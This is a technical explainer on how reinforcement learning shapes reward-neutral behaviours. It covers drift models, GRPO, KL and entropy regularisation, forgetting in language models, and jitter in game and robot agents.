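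### Two models of neutral drift

Without these distortions, only chance changes how often a reward-neutral behaviour occurs. Biologists call the equivalent process in populations *neutral drift*, and the 2026 papers on GRPO use two of their models of it.

After each draw from a Pólya urn, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. This makes that colour more likely next time, just as a rewarded sample becomes more likely. But if the urn starts with three red balls and two blue ones, the expected share of red stays at 60%. Lochab and colleagues describe GRPO as having rich-get-richer dynamics identical to the urn's.

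The comparison overstates how close one colour usually comes to taking over the urn. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the red share less, and the share settles at a value that differs from one urn to the next. Starting from three red and two blue balls, it ends above 90% in only about 5% of urns and below 50% in about 31%. Early luck can therefore have permanent effects, but it rarely brings one colour close to certainty. The urn resembles training in which the step size shrinks over time.

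In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation consists of B random draws from the previous one. If a type makes up a share q of the population, its share in the next generation has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/B. With B = 16 and q = 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.12. Unlike in the urn, this noise doesn't shrink with time, so the share keeps changing at random until the type either takes over, which is called fixation, or dies out. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive an equation of this kind for training in small steps, with the batch size as B.

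If a habit starts in 60% of successes, Wright–Fisher drift makes it fixed in about 60% of runs and eliminates it in the other 40%. This is because the habit's average share across runs stays at 0.6, and once every run has ended at 1 or 0, that average equals the fraction of runs that ended at 1.

The result requires that no update changes the habit's expected probability. Policy gradient training with separate parameters for the habit instead keeps its expected logit constant, which is slightly different. From a probability of 0.6, one logit up leads to 0.80 and one logit down leads to 0.36, so the fall is larger than the rise. With small steps, a habit that starts at 60% reaches 99% before it reaches 1% in about 54% of runs. A habit that has become rare can also recover, but slowly, because the updates shrink as either option becomes nearly certain.

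Under pure drift in probabilities, a habit that starts at 60% wins 60% of the time. If complete responses compete with wrong answers in one softmax, it wins more often, because the systematic push from the previous section favours the more common option. The figure for a particular policy may be lower or higher than 60%.

Drift also requires updates to continue for long enough. GRPO makes no update from a group in which every attempt succeeds. At a success rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failure, so drift slows to a small fraction of its earlier rate. A habit may then stay at an intermediate frequency because training has almost stopped.

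Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar looked for drift in a simulation with 12 possible answers, eight of them correct and divided among three strategies. They counted a run as fixed when one answer had a probability of at least 75% and one strategy at least 90%. Under GRPO with batches of 16, the median time to fixation was about 4,700 updates. With batches of 64, no run became fixed within the experiment's 5,000 updates. This is consistent with Wright–Fisher drift, in which fixation time is proportional to batch size, so the expected median for the larger batch would be about 19,000 updates.

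The simulation does not isolate neutral drift, though. The paper's main update rule for GRPO multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, whether or not the batch contained it. Apart from a small optional entropy term, this keeps the ratios between correct answers constant, so it cannot produce drift. The paper also describes a version that samples a group of answers and updates their logits, which does produce drift but also adds the systematic push towards common answers. The dependence on batch size supports a role for chance but does not show that chance acted alone.

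### When chance picks the winner

Lochab and colleagues separated the two effects better by varying the starting point in a simulation. Their policy had one logit for each of 20 outputs, three of which were correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with five random seeds per condition.

| Starting ratio of the three correct outputs | Winner in five runs |
|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The most likely output, 5 times |
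| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The most likely output, 5 times |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | First output 3 times, second once, third once |

Under pure drift, an output with four sevenths of the correct probability would win about 57% of runs, and its chance of winning five out of five would be about 6%. For the milder skew, where the leading output starts with 41%, that chance would be about 1%. Together, the two results are hard to explain without a systematic push. In the third condition, that push is zero at the start because no output is more common than another. Random sampling creates the first small lead, and the systematic push then enlarges it.

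Even so, the losing outputs kept some probability. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, ended at 16% of its maximum after the strong skew and 32% after the mild one. If the two losing outputs share the remainder equally, the winner held roughly 96% of the probability on correct outputs after the strong skew and 91% after the mild one.

The balance between chance and the systematic push depends on the initial gap. In the previous section's example, the fidgeting correct answer had a probability of 0.30, the plain one 0.20 and the wrong one 0.50. In units of the step size, each sample changes the log-ratio of the two correct answers by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Over n samples, the total push grows in proportion to n and the total noise in proportion to √n. If the steps are small enough that the probabilities hardly change, the push equals the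 noise after about 50 samples. If the two correct answers start at 0.26 and 0.24, this takes about 1,250 samples, so chance has much more time to reverse their order.

The choice of gradient explains why Lochab and colleagues found systematic growth while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found neutral stability. This calculation further narrows the difference between their results, because even with plain gradients, nearly equal options at first behave as though they were drifting.

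In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion as Lochab and colleagues by analysing GRPO with an unreliable checker. Their analysis treats types of answer as competing options and leaves out sampling noise. Under these assumptions, the correct type that was most likely at the start eventually takes over, as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

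When a trained policy's history is unknown, repeating the training from the same starting policy can help show whether a habit arose by chance. If the same habit prevails in every run, the cause is probably the systematic push or an unnoticed reward. If different habits prevail in different runs, chance probably decided between them.

### When a behaviour is too rare to sample

A behaviour can also disappear because the policy stops sampling it. If each sample shows the behaviour with probability p, a group of K samples has a 1 − (1 − p)^K chance of containing it at least once. With p = 0.01 and K = 8, this is 7.7%. Lochab and colleagues describe behaviours with probability far below 1/K as effectively unrecoverable, since almost no update can strengthen them.

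A behaviour with a probability of 1% still appears in one group out of 13 on average, so "beyond recovery" is too strong. How much these appearances help it recover depends on how often training returns to the same prompt. In their own language-model experiments, Lochab and colleagues went through the data twice with eight samples per prompt, so a solution to a particular problem had only a 15% chance of appearing at all if its probability was 1%.

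The threshold explains the loss of rare solutions to individual problems much better than the loss of a habit that spans many problems. Each batch in those experiments contained 512 answers to 64 prompts, so a verbal habit that occurs in 1% of answers to any prompt would appear about five times per batch and would be missing from fewer than one batch in a hundred.

Lochab and colleagues also tested a remedy that gives more weight to rare correct answers when they appear in a batch. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 74.8% to 78.3%, but accuracy on a single attempt fell from 41.8% to 39.7%. The gain over 64 attempts suggests that ordinary GRPO had suppressed some correct answers that the model could still produce. Reweighting cannot help with answers that the model never samples.

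### Random rewards as a direct test

When a coin toss decides every reward, no behaviour affects the expected return. Any change in the policy must then come from chance or from distortions in the algorithm, so training with random rewards is a direct way to test for both.

Rad and colleagues define J as the rate at which a checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. They predict that, on average, accuracy rises when J is positive, falls when J is negative and stays the same when J is zero, where only drift remains. They tested this by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, and accuracy changed direction around J = 0 as predicted.

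Other results from 2025 fit less well. Chen and colleagues report that Shao and colleagues trained Qwen-Math models with coin-toss rewards and found large gains on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Several other model families did not improve as much, and base Llama models consistently got worse. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, which they thought amplified answers that the model already favoured. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen-Math had probably seen MATH500 problems before, and suggested that training brought out memorised solutions. Oertell and colleagues disputed the gains and attributed them to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

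In December 2025, Chen and colleagues reported new runs with several models. They used groups of 16 answers for their main experiments and rewarded each answer with probability one half.

| Model and setting | Result with random rewards |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no clipping | MATH500 accuracy often rose; entropy rose |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with clipping | Accuracy could fall; entropy fell |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, harder AIME problems | No meaningful gain after 20 passes through the data |
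| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with clipping | No gain comparable to the 7B model's |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no clipping | Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with clipping | Gain comparable to that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| QwQ-32B, harder AIME problems | Steady early gains |

The gains without clipping count against the first explanation, that clipping causes the gains. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs. Chen and colleagues add a calculation in which the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part points in a random direction at each update, so it mostly cancels out over time. A correction one seventeenth as large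 that always pointed the same way would exceed the accumulated noise after about 300 updates. Clipping did have a consistent effect on entropy, which fell with clipping and rose without it. A training algorithm can therefore make a policy's behaviour more uniform even when the reward carries no information.

The 1.5B model may also have seen the test problems, yet it did not improve much, so contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that contamination doesn't account for the gains at all. Their Llama result can't establish this, because they report signs of contamination on MATH500 in both the base model and the teacher model behind R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

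Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage to them. They measure damage as the credit that correct answers would have received from an accurate checker minus the credit they received from the coin toss. For a group of 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. In both cases the coin toss gives correct answers zero credit on average, so the damage equals all the credit an accurate checker would have given. The smaller loss may explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but it doesn't explain why accuracy improves, and the source of the gains remains unsettled.

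Random rewards don't change the logits on average, but because the softmax is curved, they can still change the probabilities on average. For a policy with two options and no clipping, Chen and colleagues calculate that small random updates reduce entropy on average when the more common option has a probability below about 82%, and increase it when that probability is higher. Under their update rule, chance can therefore make a reward-neutral behaviour common without making it certain. A 60/40 split would tend to become more uneven, in favour of either option, while a habit at 90% would tend to become somewhat less dominant.

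## How regularisation and interference preserve or remove behaviour

Training objectives often contain terms besides the reward. These *regularisation* terms can determine how common a reward-neutral habit becomes. Updates from one situation can also change the habit in another, because a neural network uses the same parameters in both.

### A KL penalty keeps the original ratio

Developers often want a language model to learn a task but otherwise change little, so they penalise its distance from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two policies are identical. Training maximises E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

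*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the best policy for this objective. It adds a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants into Z gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

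If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential and Z cancel from their ratio, so π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂).

Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer with a fidget with probability 0.45, a correct answer without one with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer with probability 0.50. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies the weight of each correct answer by e² ≈ 7.4, and the new probabilities are 0.79, 0.09 and 0.12. Accuracy rises from 50% to 88%, but 90% of correct answers still contain the fidget. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior and exp(r/β) as evidence. Both kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, so the evidence favours neither and the odds between them stay at 9 to 1.

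A KL penalty pulls a behaviour's frequency towards its frequency in the reference policy. If the fidget's share is 90% in the reference policy and chance has raised it to 99%, the penalty pulls it back down. The pull weakens as the share nears 100%, because the policy rarely samples the alternative. If the fidget has its own logit, the average pull at 99.9% is only a fifth of the pull at 99%. The penalty is therefore better at preventing fixation than at reversing it.

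GRPO also changes the penalty's strength relative to the reward during training, because it divides the reward advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards but doesn't divide the penalty. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) cites Vojnovic and Yun's finding that this makes the effective β proportional to the standard deviation. As the success rate rises from 50% to 99%, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, so the penalty becomes about a fifth as strong relative to the reward. Once every attempt in a group succeeds, the reward causes no update, but the penalty still pulls the habit towards its reference frequency.

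The formula gives the best policy, but training may not reach it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. If each response has its own logit, the systematic push towards common answers may raise the fidget's share above 90% before the penalty brings it back. Lochab and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments on this push, so they didn't test how well a penalty would counter it. They cite Gai and colleagues, who found that training with a KL penalty can still amplify an imbalance between correct answers.

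A network may also be unable to represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with bigram policies, which choose each symbol by looking only at the previous one. Across eight random base models, training with a KL penalty pushed the share of valid outputs towards 100%, but the outputs became far less varied and the policy moved away from the target distribution. Another bigram policy came much closer to the target, but only 43% of its outputs were valid. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a limited policy will keep the original ratio.

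### An entropy bonus makes equal responses equally likely

To keep a policy trying different actions, developers may add a multiple of its entropy to the objective, τH(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y). Setting the derivative to zero as before gives

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

The formula no longer includes the reference policy, so two responses with equal rewards now have equal probabilities. A fidget that appears in 90% of correct answers at the start therefore falls to 50%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows in a lemma that a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a term for the reference policy. That term is constant if the reference policy makes every response equally likely.

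An entropy bonus favours giving equal probability to each equally rewarded response, rather than to each kind of behaviour. If nine correct answers contain padding and one does not, the policy that maximises entropy over those ten answers will pad 90% of the time. An entropy bonus can therefore favour padding because there are more ways to write a padded answer than a short one.

The bonus also raises the probability of wrong answers. With τ = 0.1, each wrong answer is only e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, times as likely as each correct one. But if there are a million wrong answers and two correct ones, the wrong answers together have about 96% of the probability. Lochab and colleagues note this danger, yet they claim in Theorem 5.2 that a small enough bonus leads to a policy that never gives wrong answers. That can't be exactly right, because exp(r/τ) is positive for every response. The policy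 only approaches that result as τ approaches zero.

If a developer uses both a KL penalty with weight β and an entropy bonus with weight τ, the trained policy's odds between two equally rewarded behaviours are the reference policy's odds raised to the power β/(β + τ). With β = τ, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the habit's frequency falls from 90% to 75%.

Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration terms that treat all answers alike preserve the ranking of answers by probability. Such a term can reduce a habit's probability from 90% towards 50%, but it can't make the alternative more common than the habit. Their analysis concerns training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, so exploration must overcome a reward for being common. For groups of 16 samples, a bonus for rare answers needs a coefficient above about 0.37 to prevent collapse, and two to three times that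 if it is added after GRPO's division. A reward-neutral habit gets no reward for being common, so even a small entropy bonus has the same optimum for tied responses as a large one, though it may take longer to reach it.

### Discounting and time limits

If a reward of 1 is T steps away, a habit that delays it by k steps lowers the discounted return by γᵀ(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99, a wave that delays the one-armed robot by one step lowers the return by 0.01 if the reward was immediately available, but by only about 0.00007 if it was 500 steps away. Discounting therefore does little to discourage idle movement early in a long task.

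Discounting can encourage an agent to delay a penalty. If a game agent is certain to lose 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, stalling for one step changes its return from −1 to −0.99.

A time limit without discounting discourages wasted steps less evenly. If a task takes eight steps and the limit is ten, the robot can waste two steps without losing any reward, but a third makes it fail. If the robot instead presses a button as often as it can in 1,000 steps, adding one wasted step to each ten-step press reduces the total from 100 presses to 90.

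Regularisation determines how much these costs matter. In the table, a habit starts at 90% and lowers the reward by 0.01.

| Regulariser | Habit at optimum, no cost | Habit at optimum, cost of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 90% | 88% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.002 | 90% | 6% |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.05 | 50% | 45% |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.002 | 50% | 0.7% |

A KL penalty can preserve a habit even when training penalises it. If the reference policy shows the habit 90% of the time, the reward penalty must exceed β ln 9, or about 2.2β, to bring it below 50%, where β is the KL coefficient.

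### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks each parameter slightly at every update, typically by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength. Suppose the logit for waving is a single parameter and the robot waves 90% of the time, which corresponds to a logit of 2.2. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the logit falls to 0.81 after 10,000 updates if nothing else changes it, and the robot then waves 69% of the time. In this simple policy, weight decay moves the probability of waving towards 50%, as an entropy bonus would.

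In a neural network, however, the parameters behind the wave may also help the robot press the button. Reward then keeps those parameters large, so the wave may persist. Shrinking shared parameters can also make other behaviour more or less likely, so weight decay doesn't push a habit towards any particular frequency.

Weight decay probably has a negligible effect in most reinforcement learning of language models. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives 0.000003 as a typical learning rate. At that rate, with a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, weight decay would shrink a parameter by only 0.03% over 1,000 updates.

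### Updates that affect other situations

Suppose the robot works in a kitchen and a hall. Waving lowers the return in the kitchen, where it knocks things over, but doesn't affect the return in the hall. The robot computes its waving logit as w · x(s), where w is the parameter vector and x(s) is the feature vector for room s. An update in the kitchen moves w along x(kitchen), so it changes the logit in the hall in proportion to x(kitchen) · x(hall).

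If the policy's representations of the kitchen and the hall overlap enough that each change of 1 in the logit for waving in the kitchen causes a change of 0.8 in the hall, lowering the kitchen logit by 4 lowers the hall logit by 3.2. Through this *interference*, the probability of waving in the hall falls from 90% to 27%, although training never penalised waving there. The same overlap can spread the habit to the hall if waving earns reward in the kitchen.

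Returning to the hall wouldn't necessarily restore the wave. If the robot had lost a useful skill, the drop in reward would lead training to rebuild it. But waving in the hall earns no reward, so reward wouldn't drive the robot to relearn it. A KL penalty could restore it, but only if training includes attempts in the hall, because the penalty is normally computed on the situations in the training data.

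A single update can change a deep network's behaviour more than many practitioners expect. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two value-based agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games with three random seeds each. On average, each update changed the agent's highest-valued action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

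Much of this churn didn't improve the policy. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after performance had stopped improving. Redundant actions don't seem to be the main cause, since most switches were between actions with different effects, and giving agents more redundant actions barely changed the churn. A method that widened the gaps between estimated values reduced it, which suggests that many switches were between actions with similar estimates.

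Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to noisy updates combined with a network in which each update can affect every state. Churn dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model partway through training, but fixing the data distribution had little effect. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes similar changes in both value and policy networks on data outside the training batch.

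An agent that churns this much is unlikely to keep the same reward-neutral action in a given state for long. But the figures may overstate the change in policies that output action probabilities, because small changes in logits barely alter those probabilities. Schaul and colleagues had only a preliminary result suggesting high churn in some agents with separate policy networks.

### How much reinforcement learning changes a language model

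Language models usually start reinforcement learning with many established habits. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters unchanged to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

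A KL penalty and gradient clipping had little effect on how many parameters training changed. A Qwen model trained with GRPO kept 69.8% of its parameters unchanged with them and 68.8% without them. The source of the training data mattered more. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of parameters unchanged, compared with about 7% for preference training on unfamiliar data.

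However, many of these parameters stay the same only because of rounding. The models store them in bfloat16, a number format that *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes as too coarse to record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's size. Most updates at typical learning rates are smaller than that. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in the more precise float32 format for *RL's Razor*, every parameter changed and performance was identical. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accepts that rounding hides small updates but argues that it doesn't explain where the visible ones occur. The visible updates overlap with the most influential directions in the original weights less than chance would predict.

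The number of changed parameters also predicts changes in behaviour poorly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothing and digits, then trained it only on whether a digit was odd or even. Any even label for a picture of a 4 earned the reward, so the choice between even labels was reward-neutral. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothing. The KL divergence between the new and original policies on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total size of the weight changes explained 34%. In their language-model experiments, the divergence explained 71%.

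Reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original policy than supervised fine-tuning did, even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to *on-policy* data, answers generated by the current policy. Training on these mostly reweights what the model already does, while supervised fine-tuning may pull it towards unfamiliar answers. A version that did not learn from wrong answers retained about as much as GRPO, so learning from them was not the cause.

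They go further in Theorem 5.2, claiming that policy gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. For a policy that can represent any distribution, this would preserve the ratio between correct answers exactly, as a KL penalty does. The proof treats training as a series of projections that refit the policy to its own correct answers. Plain gradient steps on response logits don't refit the policy this way, and in the earlier three-response example they raised the fidget's share from 0.60 to 0.93. On-policy data therefore makes large changes less likely but doesn't guarantee that tied habits keep their original frequencies.

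Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two training methods on larger models. They trained each model on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

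| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

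Removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Both results support the explanation that on-policy data reduces forgetting. But Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

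Two studies found similar retention by other measures. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than supervised fine-tuning did, though the model learned the new task more slowly. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot models that learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, and much worse results with supervised fine-tuning.

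A policy can also lose a behaviour without being penalised for it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports forgetting in models that process images and text, and argues that some earlier studies used too narrow a range of tasks. It also argues that KL divergence on the current task predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) found that language models can lose the ability to solve problems from the same training set that they had already mastered, even though correct answers would have earned reward. Returning to those problems sooner improved retention.

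These studies all measure skills, so they provide only indirect evidence about phrasing and other neutral habits, which could change while a model's accuracy stays the same.

### Predicting what happens to a neutral habit

The table gives the most likely outcome for a reward-neutral habit that starts at 90%.

| Training setting | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| KL penalty, habit already in the reference policy | Stays near 90% in the situations that training covers |
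| KL penalty, habit developed during training | Moves back towards its frequency in the reference policy |
| Entropy bonus | Moves towards equal use of each response, which means 50% only if both kinds have the same number of variants |
| On-policy training with small steps and no regulariser | Mostly stays in a short run, but may drift or become more dominant in a long one |
| Value-based training with a deep network | Switches often between actions with similar estimated values |
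| Situation missing from training | Stays if it shares little with the trained situations, and may otherwise grow or disappear |

The predictions for the KL penalty and the entropy bonus assume that training gets close to the optimum. If the habit also delays reward, how much of it remains depends on how the resulting reduction in return compares with β or τ. With β = 0.05, for example, a reduction of 0.2 would lower the habit's probability from 90% to about 14%.

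## Surplus movements in games and robots

Game agents often *jitter*, switching between actions many times a second so that one action undoes the last. In Breakout, the paddle may twitch while the ball is still far away. Healthy animals rarely move this way, because movement uses energy and can injure them. Most games don't penalise agents for moving, so jitter isn't necessarily a sign of a poor policy.

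A game agent also gets no special benefit from keeping still. Doing nothing saves no energy, and the network does the same amount of computation in every frame, so idling doesn't give it more time to plan. Suppose a game offers 15 actions, one of which is "do nothing". When all 15 are equally good and the policy chooses evenly among them, the character on average idles in only one frame out of 15 and changes its action from one frame to the next 14 times out of 15.

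If this explanation is right, jitter should fade wherever movement affects the return. The paddle should steady as the ball approaches, a character on a narrow ledge should walk in a straight line, and an agent penalised for every movement should jitter less everywhere.

### Other causes of jitter

Jitter can also occur when value estimates cross, as described earlier. After training, the estimates cross only because the network's output changes from one frame to the next. If a slight change in one pixel's colour reverses the preferred action, the estimates depend on irrelevant details, and the jitter does indicate a weakness.

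Such jitter can also slow learning. A character that steps left or right at random is typically only about ten steps from its starting point after 100 steps, so it explores little of the game. The many irrelevant actions also make it harder to identify the ones that earned the reward.

Some jitter may be useful. To speed up training, developers sometimes show an agent only every second frame, so it can't tell exactly where the ball is. Moving the paddle back and forth may then cover more of the ball's possible arrival points. If so, the jitter should shrink when the agent sees every frame.

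A small penalty for movement can help distinguish these causes. If the jitter is neutral or comes from crossing estimates, the penalty should reduce it without lowering the game score. If the jitter compensates for poor observation, suppressing it should lower the score.

### Why free effort favours full strength

Rapid switching can also be the best way to control a body. In *bang-bang control*, a controller switches between full strength in one direction and full strength in the other. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory, to explain when this is optimal.

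Suppose a motor can apply any force a between −1 and 1, and the situation s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a. The agent earns r(s) and pays c(a) for its effort. At each moment, the best force must maximise

r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s)a)

where p measures how much a small change in the situation would add to future reward. Only two of these terms depend on a. If k = p · g(s) is the value of one more unit of force, the agent should therefore maximise ka − c(a).

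If effort carries no penalty, ka is a straight line with its maximum at one end of the range, so the motor should always push at full strength. If the penalty equals the size of the force, the motor should push only when k is above 1 or below −1, and then at full strength, which is called *bang-off-bang* control. If the penalty is a², setting the derivative k − 2a to zero gives a = k/2, up to the motor's limit.

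| Value of force, k | Best force, no cost | Best force, linear cost | Best force, quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |

When k changes from 0.4 to −0.4, a motor whose effort is not penalised switches from full strength forwards to full strength backwards. With the quadratic penalty on effort, it adjusts only slightly.

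A quadratic penalty on force favours smooth action because each extra unit of force adds more to the penalty than the one before. A motor can produce an average force of 0.5 by pushing at full strength half the time or at half strength all the time. A linear penalty averages 0.5 in both cases, while a quadratic penalty averages 0.5 for the pulses and 0.25 for the steady push.

If the force has no effect on future reward, k stays at zero, and without a penalty on force, every force is equally good. An observer may therefore see the same rapid switching in a policy whose choice of force doesn't affect its reward and in one that needs full force to earn its reward.

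Seyde and colleagues tested how often full force is enough to perform well in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of standard simulated movement tasks. Using four learning algorithms, they trained some policies that could choose any force in the range and others that could choose only the two extremes. The restricted policies generally performed about as well. The unrestricted ones often learned to use mostly extreme forces anyway, particularly on tasks with a spinning finger, a two-legged walker and a four-legged runner.

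Performance was also similar when the sensors were noisy, delayed or stuck. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the simulated bodies smooth out the sudden changes in force, which would make a real motor wear out faster.

The behaviour changed when effort was penalised. One task, swinging up a pole and balancing it, penalises large forces. The unrestricted policy used extreme forces for the swing and almost none while balancing. Seyde and colleagues also trained the walker and the four-legged runner with and without a quadratic penalty on force and a penalty on changes between successive actions. The penalties made the runner's actions smaller and smoother, as the theory predicts.

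### Charging game agents for shaking

Similar penalties work in 3D games. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) noticed that agents in the game Banana Collector scored well but kept shaking and spinning, which unsettled human players. They defined a penalty for these movements and trained agents to keep it low.

A fixed charge might stop an agent from learning the game at all, so Ho and colleagues made the charge depend on the agent's recent average score V. Its weight is

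W / (1 + exp(−(V − V₀)/h))

where W is the maximum weight, h controls how gradually the charge rises, and V₀ is a target score. They suggest setting V₀ to 80% of the best score achieved without the charge. When V is 3h below the target, the weight is about 5% of W. It reaches 50% at the target and about 95% when V is 3h above it.

The trained agents shook and spun much less in Banana Collector and in games from another collection, DMLab-30, while performing about as well. They also outscored human players while shaking less, though they spun slightly more. Most of the original movement was therefore unnecessary for a high score. But Ho and colleagues note that an agent needs a little shaking to collect bananas effectively, so banning it altogether would have lowered the score.

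These results support the prediction that jitter fades when it is penalised. They don't show whether the jitter came from the agents' indifference between actions or from unstable value estimates, because a penalty can reduce jitter from either cause.

### The lander that keeps firing

Another often-noticed surplus movement is a simulated lunar lander firing its engines after it has landed. In a comment on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, a 2025 post by 1a3orn, a reader called emanuelr claimed that a lander trained with PPO keeps firing at random because training keeps it close to its original random policy. The comment includes no data, but the explanation can be checked against the reward and the training method.

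Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation lists a penalty of 0.3 points for each frame the main engine fires and 0.03 for each frame a side engine fires. A random policy that chooses equally among the main engine, the two side engines and doing nothing loses 0.09 points per frame on average, or 45 points over 500 frames. By comparison, a hand-written controller loses about 30 points for fuel over an entire landing, according to a comment in *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of an earlier version.

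Firing the engines also delays a much larger reward. The attempt doesn't end when the lander's legs touch the ground. The lander earns 100 points only once it has come to rest, and each engine burst disturbs it again. If it keeps firing until the attempt stops at 1,000 frames, it never receives those points.

A short burst is penalised much less than constant firing. Running a side engine for ten extra frames loses 0.3 points in fuel. If the burst also delays the 100 points by ten frames, discounting at γ = 0.999 takes off about another point. These losses are small next to the 200 points an attempt must score to count as a solution, so training could easily leave some of these bursts in place.

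The environment version also matters. According to Gymnasium's version history, version 2 changed the environment to count the energy spent, so a lander trained on an older version may not have been penalised for using fuel. The comment doesn't specify a version.

The suggested cause doesn't fit the usual form of PPO either. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that penalises the KL divergence from the policy that collected the latest data. After each round of updates, the newest policy becomes the reference, so the penalty limits each change but not the total distance from the starting policy. The probability of firing would fall from 75% to below 1% in about 430 rounds if each round reduced it by 1% of its current value.

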